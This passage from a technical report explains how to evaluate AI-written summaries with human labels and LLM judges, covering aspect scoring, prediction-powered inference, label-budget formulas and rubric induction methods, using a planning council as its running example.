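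The final score was worth collecting. Kocmi and colleagues also applied the MQM formula to the errors their raters had marked. In both groups that used the new method, the raters' overall scores matched the earlier evaluation better than the formula's scores did (a Kendall correlation of 0.23 against 0.17 in one group, and 0.25 against 0.24 in the other). One weakness of the formula is that it penalises length. If a text and its translation are both repeated, the penalty doubles although the quality is the same, whereas a rater who has just marked the errors can allow for the repetition.

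Letting software mark the errors first can also save time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), experts who started from automatic marks still had to read everything, but they took 12% less time on Chinese-to-English translations and only 2% less on English-to-German.

### Combining aspect scores into one

If the council collects aspect scores, it may still need one number to decide what to publish. The usual choice is a weighted average:

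overall score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄

Each a is an aspect score, and the weights add up to 1. Most teams weight every aspect equally. Suppose one summary scores 5 on coherence, fluency and relevance but 2 on consistency, because it misstates the planning decision. Another scores 4 on everything. With equal weights, the first summary gets 4.25 and the second gets 4.0, so the council would prefer the one that misstates the decision.

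In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out that weighting aspects equally assumes they are equally important. They recommend also asking raters for an overall preference. Raising the weight on consistency to 0.4 and lowering the others to 0.2 each would reverse the council's result (3.8 against 4.0). But any weighted average still lets good prose make up for a false statement, which a minimum score for consistency would prevent.

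The council could also estimate the weights by regressing overall scores on aspect scores for the same summaries. This works badly when the aspect scores are strongly correlated. The standard error of a weight grows with the square root of its variance inflation factor (VIF), so a VIF of 10 makes it more than three times as large as it would be with uncorrelated aspects. With 50 summaries, the weights could change a lot from one sample to the next. The regression might still predict overall scores fairly well, but its weights would not be a reliable measure of what raters care about.

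Averaging ratings can mislead even when there is only one question. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding opinions to whole numbers can reverse a preference. For example, a rater whose real opinions lie anywhere between 0 and 5 might always round up. If the rater thinks every text from model X is worth 3.9, they all get a 4. If half of model Y's texts are worth 3.1 and half are worth 4.1, they get 4s and 5s. Y then has a higher average rating than X (4.5 against 4), although the rater thinks its texts are worth less on average (3.6 against 3.9).

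| | True average | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Model Y | 3.6 | 4.5 |

A rater can prefer X but give Y higher ratings. This can only happen when the true averages are less than one point apart, which is common when a team compares two versions of the same tool. Finer scales reduce the problem.

They also ran an experiment with 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Averaging their ratings on a 1-to-5 scale produced two of the five results the researchers expected. Asking people for the probability that one writer was better than another produced all five. The expected results were partly assumptions, such as that each model writes better stories than the next smaller one. The average ratings favored the larger model in every pair, but two of the differences were not statistically significant. So the experiment is better evidence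 that ratings can miss real preferences than that they often reverse them. Asking for a probability compares whole systems and doesn't label individual texts, so it can't replace ratings for calibrating a judge.

### Agreement with a judge on each aspect

A judge can be good on one aspect and poor on another, and labels for overall quality may not reveal this. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median score on 21 questions, using a weighted kappa that penalizes disagreements in proportion to the square of their size. Kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across the questions, and the experts' agreement with one another varied almost as widely.

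| Question | Two experts (median of three pairs) | Experts' median score and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Empathy | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

*Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reported that models judged empathy "almost as well as human experts". That fits the medians, which were 0.60 for Gemini and 0.58 for the experts, but not the results for dismissing emotions, which a company checking a support chatbot might care about most. The comparison also slightly favours Gemini, because its target was a pooled score.

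Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether someone had shown understanding. The judge mostly followed the same pattern. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between its agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.67. The council could save money by having two planning officers rate ten summaries first, and rewriting the question for any aspect they can't agree on before it buys labels for a judge.

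Kumar and colleagues suggest that experts were less reliable on one questionnaire because it treats empathy as a single quality instead of breaking it into parts. Their figures don't support this very well. Expert reliability on the empathy question was 0.53, close to the median for all 21 questions, and the questionnaire's low average is due more to low reliability on fluency. Each questionnaire was also used on different conversations, so the study can't show whether splitting a question improves agreement.

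Expert ratings may not be the right target for every aspect. On six of the nine questions about how a reply would make someone feel, crowdworkers came closer than experts to what the people seeking support had reported (a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Some of that agreement might arise only because crowdworkers and support-seekers both rate generously. Still, the council should probably ask residents whether they find its summaries clear, and planning officers whether the summaries are accurate.

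### One score or four for the same money

No study described here timed one overall score against four aspect scores on the same texts, so the council has to assume the ratio between the two times. Its earlier budget allowed a specialist ten minutes to read a planning report and its summary and give four scores. If reading takes seven of those minutes and each score takes 45 seconds, a single overall score takes 7.75 minutes. At that rate, 120 overall scores take 15.5 hours and cost $930 at $60 an hour.

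With R as the reading time and q as the time per score, the number of summaries that the same money covers with four scores is

n = 120 × (R + q) / (R + 4q)

The table gives the result for three reading times, with one rater per summary. The last column is the confidence interval for a judge with a measured ρ of 0.5. With 120 holistic scores, that interval is 0.35 to 0.62.

| Reading time | Time for one score | Time for four scores | Summaries with four scores | Interval for ρ |
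|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 7.75 minutes | 10 minutes | 93 | 0.33–0.64 |
| 2 minutes | 2.75 minutes | 5 minutes | 66 | 0.29–0.66 |
| 30 seconds | 1.25 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 42 | 0.23–0.70 |

For long planning reports, collecting three extra scores per summary leaves the council with 93 rated summaries, 27 fewer than with an overall score alone, and hardly widens the interval. The council can also check its judge on each aspect, and could find out that it is good on fluency but poor on consistency. For short texts such as product descriptions, collecting four scores would shrink the sample by almost two thirds, so a single overall score looks better unless the team needs to know what is wrong.

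The council could also ask raters for the four aspect scores first and an overall score last, much as Error Span Annotation does. At 10.75 minutes per summary, raters could score 86 summaries. The council wouldn't have to choose weights for the aspects, and the interval for ρ would still be about 0.32 to 0.65.

Some aspects take less time to rate than others. Steen and Markert chose coherence and repetition partly because raters can judge them without the source article. If the council asked about coherence separately, a rater could score a one-paragraph summary in a minute or two without opening the planning report. The council could then reserve the seven-minute readings for consistency and relevance.

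## Statistical theory of how many human labels a judge can save

People will rate only a small share of the 3,000 summaries that the council's tool writes each month, but a judge can score all of them. When the council wants to estimate an average, such as the mean quality of this month's summaries, the judge's scores can replace some of the human labels without biasing the result. The number of labels saved depends mainly on the correlation ρ between judge and human scores, and is modest at typical correlations. Using the judge's scores this way doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to measure ρ or improve the judge's scores for individual summaries.

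### Human labels alone

Suppose people's scores for different summaries have a standard deviation σ of 1 point. The average of n randomly chosen labels then has a standard error of σ/√n and a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 times that.

| Labels | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.39 |
| 50 | ±0.28 |
| 100 | ±0.20 |
| 200 | ±0.14 |
| 400 | ±0.10 |
| 800 | ±0.07 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The council has to first decide how precise an answer it needs, because there is no threshold at 50, 100 or any other number of labels.

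The same holds for detecting a change. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change), the standard formula for detecting that an average differs from a fixed target by Δ points is

n = σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

The council would need 49 labels to notice that quality had fallen 0.4 points below its target, 196 labels for a fall of 0.2, and 784 for a fall of 0.1.

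Simulated comparisons of two models behave in much the same way. When Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues cut the typical gap between the models to a quarter of its size, the number of choices needed with one rater per pair rose from 338 to 4,491. That is 13 times as many, compared with 16 times under the square-root rule. They kept collecting votes until one model's share exceeded 50% by more than √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of votes and δ is the acceptable risk of error, so they didn't have to guess the gap in advance. That margin is strictly valid only for a single check, and checking after every vote makes the real risk somewhat higher than δ.

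### Correcting the judge's average

Bias correction uses a random labelled sample to remove the judge's average error. Suppose people label 50 of the 3,000 summaries and give them an average of 3.60, while the judge's average is 4.20 on those 50 and 4.10 on the rest. The corrected average is

4.10 − (4.20 − 3.60) = 3.50

This works because the average gap in a random sample matches, apart from chance, the average gap across the full set. It would fail if the council labelled the 50 summaries that looked worst. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and many researchers have since applied it to AI evaluation. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of this work assumes earlier answers did not influence which items people labelled.

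The estimate is unbiased, but it isn't always precise. With n labelled and U unlabelled items, its variance is

(variance of judge scores) / U + (variance of the gap) / n

The judge is cheap, so U is large and the first term hardly matters. The second depends on how much the gap varies between summaries. If judge and human scores both have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the gap is 2(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 this equals the variance of the human scores, so using the judge would make the council's estimate no more precise than the average of its 50 human labels. At ρ = 0.3 the corrected estimate would be worse than the human average alone.

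A later version, PPI++, fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average on labelled items)

In the example the judge scored the labelled summaries 0.10 higher than the others, which suggests that people happened to get a slightly good batch. The human average should therefore come down a little, and λ determines how far. At λ = 0 the council ignores the judge and reports 3.60, and at λ = 1 it gets the plain correction, 3.50. The best value is

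λ = covariance of judge and human scores / [(1 + n/U) × variance of judge scores]

With ρ = 0.5 and equal spreads, λ is about 0.49 and the estimate is 3.55. Its margin of error is ±0.24, compared with ±0.28 for the human labels alone. The council would have needed about 66 human labels to get ±0.24 without a judge, so its 50 labels and 3,000 judge scores have an effective sample size of about 66.

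With the best λ, a bad judge can't make the estimate less precise than human labels alone, although the estimate of λ is unreliable with very few labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that a curve can replace λ when human scores don't rise linearly with the judge's. No method that uses only the judge's scores, and stays unbiased in large samples, can be more precise than one using the best such curve. Their rule of thumb is that a judge reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about ρ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves about a quarter of the labels, and halving the number takes a correlation of about 0.71.

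### Kim's formula for the number of labels

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) draws on a different field, the statistics of missing data. The judge has scored every item, but most of the human scores are missing. One can predict the missing scores from the judge's, or use only the human scores and weight each by the inverse of its item's chance of being sampled. The doubly robust estimator combines these methods. It predicts a human score for every item, then adds the prediction errors on the labelled items, each multiplied by that item's weight. If people label 50 of 3,000 summaries, each labelled summary stands for 60, so its error is multiplied by 60.

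The name refers to the result being valid if either the prediction or the sampling chances are right. In ordinary missing-data problems, such as patients dropping out of a trial, researchers have to guess at both. The council draws the sample itself, so it knows the chances exactly, and the estimate is valid however bad the judge is.

Kim uses the variance of this estimator to work out how many labels a study needs. The formula has four quantities:

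- n* is the number of labels that would give the desired precision with no judge (the target effective sample size).
- N is the total number of items that the judge scores, including the labelled ones.
- n is the number of items that people label.
- ρ² is the squared correlation between the human scores and the scores predicted from the judge.

Every item has the same chance π = n/N of getting a label. (Sampling more heavily where the judge is weak can save a little more.) Kim sets the variance of n* human labels equal to the variance of the combined estimate:

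σ²/n* = (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − ρ²)]

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people labelled all N items, since even 3,000 summaries are only a sample of what the tool will produce. The second is the penalty for leaving most of them to the judge. Since (1 − π)/π equals N/n − 1, dividing by σ² and multiplying by N gives

N/n* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²) = ρ² + (N/n)(1 − ρ²)

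and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

In Kim's example, an investigator wants the precision of 200 human labels, ρ² is 0.7, and the judge scores 2,000 items. The investigator needs 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7) = 64.5 human labels, which rounds up to 65.

As N grows, n approaches a floor of n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 in this example. Judging 2 million items instead of 2,000 would therefore save at most five more labels. More judging helps most when N is small and the judge is good. For a target of 100 labels and ρ² = 0.8, doubling N from 200 to 400 cuts the human labels from about 33 to 25, but with ρ² = 0.1 it only cuts them from 95 to 92.

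The table applies the formula to the council's 3,000 summaries and a target of 200 labels, which corresponds to a margin of ±0.14.

| ρ | ρ² | Labels needed | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 184 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 153 | 47 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 106 | 94 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 63 | 137 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 41 | 159 |

At $10 for a specialist's ten-minute sitting, a judge with ρ = 0.5 would save the council $470 a month.

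The formula's weak point is ρ², which has to be estimated from a pilot study. The council's 50-summary pilot put ρ between 0.26 and 0.68, and over that range the number of labels required falls from 188 to 111. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the study will collect too few labels. If Kim's investigator collects 65 labels assuming that ρ² is 0.7, but the true value is 0.5, the effective sample size will be 126 instead of 200. Kim recommends calculating n with a deliberately low ρ², or trying a range of values.

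A pilot can overestimate ρ even with a large sample if its items are unrepresentative or the council tuned the judge on the same labels. The pilot's ρ will also be too high if three people rate each pilot summary but only one person rates each summary in the main study, because pooled ratings are easier for the judge to predict than one person's.

### Pass-or-fail judgements

When the judge only passes or fails each text, it can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good texts that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad texts that it fails ("good" and "bad" according to people). If the judge passes a share p of all texts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates the true pass rate θ as

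θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the council's judge passes 90% of good summaries, fails 70% of bad ones, and passes 60% of this month's summaries overall. The true pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5. If 50 of 100 summaries are good, the judge passes 45 of them and wrongly passes 15 of the 50 bad ones, which gives the observed 60%.

This judge overestimates the pass rate when the true rate is below 75%, because there are many bad summaries it can pass by mistake, and underestimates it when the true rate is above 75%.

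The correction adds error of its own, because q₀ and q₁ are estimated from a limited number of labels and dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies their errors. The table compares the correction with three other ways of using the same 200 random labels in a month when the true pass rate is 50%. The figure for plain prediction-powered inference uses a variance formula from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

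| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±9.4 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±6.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±5.6 |

The council would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and counting how many of the 200 summaries people passed than by using the sensitivity and specificity correction. When q₀ and q₁ are equal and the judge is right less than about 85% of the time, human labels alone are more precise than this correction whatever the true pass rate. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the correction is more precise only for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%.

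Current judges often fall short of this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two chatbot answers. For all seven, human labels alone gave more precise estimates than the correction, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the boundary. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to make the correction more precise than human labels alone.

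In another example from the same paper, about 200 labels give an interval less than 0.1 wide, compared with 0.19 for the council. This example isn't a good guide to how many labels most projects need, because its estimated true pass rate is zero and the interval can extend only upward. The estimate is zero because the judge, which has the same error rates as the council's, passes 30% of texts, and it would pass that many even if all of them were bad.

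The sensitivity and specificity correction is still useful when the labels come from a different mix of texts. Say the council reuses labels from a month when people and the judge each passed 75% of summaries, so the average gap was zero. This month people would pass only 50%, but the judge passes 60%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would leave the estimate at 60%. The correction would give 50%, provided the judge still makes each kind of error at the same rate. A team that can label a fresh random sample every month can avoid this problem without the correction.

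### Why a judge rarely does better than halving the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on these savings for pass-or-fail scores that applies to the newest models in particular. If the evaluated model gets a share b of its answers right, and the judge's verdict is correct for a share between 50% and b, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The number of labels needed is at least 1 − ρ² times the original number, so the judge can at best halve it. They also proved that for pass-or-fail scores, no other unbiased method using the same verdicts beats prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

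This is because a good model makes few mistakes for the judge to find. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and each judge agrees with people on 900 of the 1,000, then each judge makes 100 errors, as many as there are bad answers.

| Bad answers the judge catches (of 100) | Good answers it rejects (of 900) | ρ² | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 44% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 20% |
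| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The judge in the last row is useless despite its 90% agreement, because it passes everything. Strictly, its correlation is undefined, since its verdicts never vary. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't guarantee any saving, and a team planning a study should ask for ρ² instead.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either, if nobody corrects the judge's scores. Suppose several models each correctly answer every yes-or-no question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. The judge will mark those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real results are less extreme, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade the ten top models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking changed a great deal. Llama's accuracy on the test was 79%.

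Measured savings mostly stayed within the limit. On MMLU, strong judges such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet saved more than half of the labels only when they graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The saving was often far below half. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers in place of experts, some savings came close to half but none exceeded it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, the saving just passed half for a model whose accuracy was 5% lower than the judge's.

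Better models won't remove the limit by themselves, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, and the models being evaluated will improve too. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. Cutting the labels to a tenth would therefore require a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

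That can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. It can also happen when the evaluated model is cheap. The council may well run its tool on a small model to save money, and could then use a much stronger model as the judge. It can use the labels it already has to check whether the limit applies. If people pass 90% of its summaries and the judge agrees with them on 85%, the judge can't save more than half of the labels. With the same agreement but a 60% pass rate, the limit doesn't apply, and the saving might be larger.

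For chatbot preferences, a newer judge doesn't seem to get near the limit. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human choices between two models' answers. If there were no ties and the judge and the humans each chose both answers equally often, the correlation would be about 0.37 and the judge would save 13% of the human labels. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so even an ideal judge couldn't match all of these choices.

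### Why published savings range from 7% to 50%

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) collected about 10,000 human judgements of machine summaries and answers to questions, and combined them with automatic metrics. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, which got its name five years later. It reduced their costs by only 7–13%.

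One reason was that the metrics were weak. Most of them counted words shared with a reference text, and the correlation with human judgements was 0.31 on one question-answering system. In the question-answering data, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but scored below 0.5 on the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L, often because they used different words from the reference.

The other reason was noise in the human ratings. Let γ be the variance between raters on the same item divided by the variance in true quality between items. If ρ is now the metric's correlation with true quality, instead of with noisy labels, the share of labels still needed is

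(1 − ρ² + γ) / (1 + γ)

For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00, so a metric with ρ = 0.5 would still require 1.75/2, or 87.5%, of the labels. Even a perfect metric would save only half, because placing its scores on the human scale would still take human ratings, which are noisy. Across their tasks, Chaganty and colleagues estimated that a perfect metric would have saved 58–86% of the labels, and that perfectly consistent raters with the existing metrics would have saved 30–41%.

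They reduced γ to 0.36 by asking workers to edit each summary until it was good and measuring how much the workers changed. This made the metric more useful but raised the price from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary. Without a metric, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1 + γ, so editing reduces it by about a third (1.36 against 2.00), far too little to offset the higher price. With a perfect metric, the number is proportional to γ alone, and the two methods would cost about the same. Editing might be worth paying for if the edits themselves are useful, but not just to get more from a judge.

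Five years later, Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, reported needing only about 50% of the usual human labels. Most of the saving came from stopping early. The team collected labels in batches, checked each pair of systems after every batch, and stopped labelling a pair once one system was clearly ahead, so easy pairs needed few labels. This worked even without a metric. Their metrics weren't dramatically better than earlier ones, and on their own reached the same conclusion as people in only about half of the comparisons between systems.

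| Task | Share of labels used, people only | Share used with the best metric | Saving due to the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 59% | 49% | 17% |
| News summaries (relevance) | 43% | 39% | 9% |
| Translation | 34% | 33% | 3% |

The last column gives the fair test of the metric because it compares the two ways of stopping early. The savings there are close to those of Chaganty and colleagues. Even with a simulated perfect metric, the team used 38% of the labels, compared with 43% without a metric.

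When labelling stopped early, 35% of the translation comparisons also showed a difference between systems that the full set of human labels did not support. Deriu and colleagues suggest that the extra metric scores made small differences detectable, but the figure was also 35% when they used no metric. More likely, this happened because they checked for a difference after every batch and stopped at the first positive result, which makes false positives more likely.

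A judge also saves a smaller share of the labels when comparing two systems than when estimating one system's average. If both systems process the same inputs, the saving depends on how strongly the difference between the judge's two scores correlates with the difference between the human scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured these correlations on six translation datasets. The average correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 for single scores and 0.17 to 0.25 for differences. A metric with a correlation of 0.25 saves about 6% of the labels. These averages include many weak metrics, and the best ones save more.

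Human labels are still necessary, however small the saving. When Gao and colleagues built 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge, without any human labels, the intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When they added human labels through prediction-powered inference, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

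Using the same inputs for both systems usually saved far more human labels than using the metric did. With human labels alone, using different inputs for each system raised the variance by between 16% and 181%, depending on the dataset. If the council wants to compare its tool with staff, it should have both summarise the same planning reports. On the dataset with the largest increase, 100 reports summarised by both would give as precise a comparison as separate sets of 281 reports for each.

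## Learning curves for adapting a judge with few labels

With ρ = 0.5, the council's judge would save 47 of the 200 labels needed to estimate each month's average. If the council could raise ρ to 0.7, the judge would save 94, and its scores for individual summaries would also improve. Human labels can raise ρ, but published figures for the number needed range from a handful to several hundred. Much of this variation arises because the methods have to learn different things from the labels.

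### What each method learns from labels

The simplest method is to paste a few labelled summaries into the judge's prompt, leaving the model and its rubric unchanged. The examples show the judge how strict the raters are and what they care about. If planning officers give a 2 to any summary that leaves out the conditions attached to a planning permission, two or three examples may be enough to make this clear.

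The council could also have a language model infer a rubric from the labels. The model has already learned roughly what makes a summary good, so it can draft plausible rules from a few examples. Choosing the best of several drafts takes more labels. With 30 labels, a measured correlation of around 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14. If the errors are independent, a rubric with a true correlation of 0.6 will score lower than one with a true correlation of 0.5 about three times in ten.

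Another method scores every summary with several metrics and uses the labels to estimate a weight for each metric. Each added metric requires estimating another weight and increases the chance that a useless metric fits the labels by luck.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters until its scores match the labels. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has eight billion parameters. Most of them barely need to change because the model can already process text. But with so many to adjust, it can memorise a small set of labels without learning what the raters look for.

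### Examples in the prompt

Adding more than three to five examples to the prompt usually helps little. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found this when it varied the number from 0 to 15 on five datasets and measured whether each model could stand in for a human annotator. There were exceptions, including a dataset on which two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a related task, grading how relevant search results are to a topic. In its method, a language model writes a program that does the grading. Sixteen labelled passages per topic raised agreement with human assessors (alpha) by 0.096 to 0.166, and more than half of that gain came from the first four, one for each grade. The labels probably helped because the written guidelines did not clearly define the boundaries between grades. At sixteen per topic, a collection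 with 36 topics would need 576 labelled passages.

Examples can also make a judge worse. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini three labelled summaries, its Spearman correlation with the experts on SummEval coherence fell from 0.50 to 0.37. This drop wasn't typical even of their own tests. On NewsRoom, another set of news summaries, three examples improved Llama 3.3 70B on all four aspects and raised its correlation on informativeness from 0.46 to 0.63. Li and colleagues picked the examples at random, and three random summaries may all have similar scores or be unusual.

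A small test may not reveal whether prompt examples helped or hurt. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) drew prompt examples from 20 of its 30 annotated samples and tested on the other 10. Average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but an improvement of 0.6 on a single test sample could account for the whole gain.

### Rubrics inferred from 30 labels

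HypoEval makes better use of a small set of labels by splitting the aspect being judged into narrower ones. To adapt a judge of coherence, it needs a coherence label for each of 30 summaries.

1. A language model reads five of the labelled summaries, along with notes on 15 papers about evaluating summaries, and drafts five rubrics. Each rubric covers one narrow quality, such as logical order or consistent tone, and describes what deserves each score from 1 to 5.
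2. The judge scores the five summaries under each rubric, and the system gives each rubric a reward based on how close its scores came to the labels.
3. The system goes through the other 25 summaries one at a time, using up to ten of the best rubrics so far. It sets aside summaries that too many of them miss by more than half a point. Once it has ten of these, the model writes new rubrics to explain them and revises the rubrics over six rounds.
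4. The system builds a final bank of up to 20 rubrics, taking at most half from this process and at most half from drafts based on the papers alone.
5. The judge scores all 30 summaries under every rubric in the bank. The system keeps the five whose scores have the highest Pearson correlation with the labels. A new summary's coherence score is the plain average of its scores under those five.

The reward in steps 2 and 3 is

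reward = average of (1 − error² / 16) + 0.5 × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of summaries the system has processed so far, and n is the number on which it has tried this rubric. The second term favours rubrics the system has rarely tried, so that one unlucky summary doesn't eliminate a good rubric. After 20 summaries, a rubric that is always one point off gets 1.32 if the system has tried it on five of them, and 1.13 if on all 20.

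Step 5 keeps five of 20 rubrics based on only 30 labels, so some of the five will be there by chance. Keeping five instead of one limits the effect of choosing a poor rubric.

Li and colleagues tested the result on 640 other SummEval summaries.

| Judge of coherence | Labels | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, unaided | 0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples in the prompt | 3 | 0.37 |
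| GPT-4o-mini, five rubrics written without labels | 0 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HypoEval | 30 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 30 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 200 | 0.57 |

The most surprising result is in the third row, where the model wrote five rubrics from its general knowledge, without labels or papers. This produced 0.05 of the 0.08 improvement, and the labels and papers together added the other 0.03.

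Doing without the labels and papers lowered correlations by an average of 7.25% across the four datasets. The loss was largest on matters of taste. The correlation for how likable a story is fell from 0.53 to 0.45 with GPT-4o-mini and to 0.37 with Llama 3.3 70B. On one dataset, the rubrics written without labels were better at judging whether a story follows its prompt (0.58 against 0.49 with GPT-4o-mini). A model can probably work out what following a prompt means without labels, but not what a particular group of readers enjoys.

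Scoring each rubric separately also helps. When Li and colleagues put all five rubrics into one prompt and asked for a single score, the correlation on coherence fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The errors in separate scores are partly independent, so averaging reduces them. The average of five whole-number scores can also take 21 different values, instead of the five possible for a single score, so fewer summaries tie.

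With three raters per summary, labeling 30 summaries on four aspects for HypoEval takes 360 ratings, and labeling 200 for fine-tuning takes 2,400. If the council pays a specialist $10 to rate one summary on all four aspects, the 30 summaries would cost $900 and the 200 would cost $6,000. Using one rater per summary would cost a third as much, but the labels would be noisier, and HypoEval's results don't show how well it works with noisier labels.

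Fine-tuning was still improving between 30 and 200 labels, at least on coherence, but two points tell us little about the shape of the curve, and the gain varied a lot between aspects. On NewsRoom informativeness, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.69, better than HypoEval's 0.62 with GPT-4o-mini. On story coherence, it stayed at 0.40. The fine-tuned model was much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of HypoEval's two judges, so the table doesn't show how well a stronger model would do after fine-tuning.

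HypoEval scored 0.51 on consistency with GPT-4o-mini, slightly below the unaided judge's 0.54. Most SummEval summaries have a consistency score near 5. If nine in ten were faultless, a random sample of 30 to label would include only about three with errors. The council may face the same problem if its tool rarely misstates a decision.

Rubrics inferred from one dataset worked about as well on another, with an average change of less than 1%. On SummEval coherence, for example, those inferred from NewsRoom scored 0.59, as good as those inferred from SummEval itself. Both datasets contain news summaries, so this is a weak test of transfer. The result also fits the finding that the labels contributed little, since rubrics that mostly reflect the model's general knowledge should work on any similar dataset.

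Changing the model made little difference either. Performance fell by 2.0% when Llama 3.3 70B applied rubrics written by GPT-4o-mini, and rose by 1.4% when GPT-4o-mini applied rubrics written by Llama. Li and colleagues also reworded the scoring instructions in ten ways for two aspects. Spearman correlation varied 47.5% less across these rewordings with HypoEval than with direct scoring.

An earlier method, AutoCalibrate, shows how easy it is to understate the number of labels used. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 infers scoring criteria from small samples of labelled texts. For summaries, it writes 60 drafts of the criteria, each from 4 to 12 examples, but AutoCalibrate then scores the whole labelled set under each draft. It keeps the best drafts, asks GPT-4 to revise them using texts where their scores disagreed with the experts', and picks the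 final criteria by correlation with the labels.

Eight to 12 examples per draft were enough on every task, but choosing between drafts uses the whole labelled set, which Li and colleagues say contained up to 188 summaries. The method could therefore be described as needing eight labels or 188.

AutoCalibrate raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation from 0.493 to 0.529 on SummEval and from 0.578 to 0.638 on NewsRoom. The plain GPT-4 prompt was a weak baseline because it contained no scoring criteria, so some of the gain may come from having any criteria, whether or not labels were used to develop them. The revision step had a smaller effect, adding 0.01 to 0.04 on the NewsRoom aspects.

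### Weighted metrics from about 80 labels

Many teams have only a thumbs up or down from users, not detailed ratings. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns such signals into a weighted set of metrics.

A language model first generates 17 metrics for the task. Ten use a single criterion each, five use a full rubric, one puts labelled examples in the judge's prompt, and one uses an automatically optimised prompt. The system adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics, then uses a search tool and a language model to retrieve the 30 that look most relevant. It scores the labelled items with all 30 and fits a regression to set the weight of each metric.

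Ordinary regression would struggle to estimate 30 weights from fewer than 100 labels, especially as many of the metrics overlap. AutoMetrics uses partial least squares instead. It looks for the set of weights w, with squares that add up to 1, that maximises

covariance(Xw, y)²

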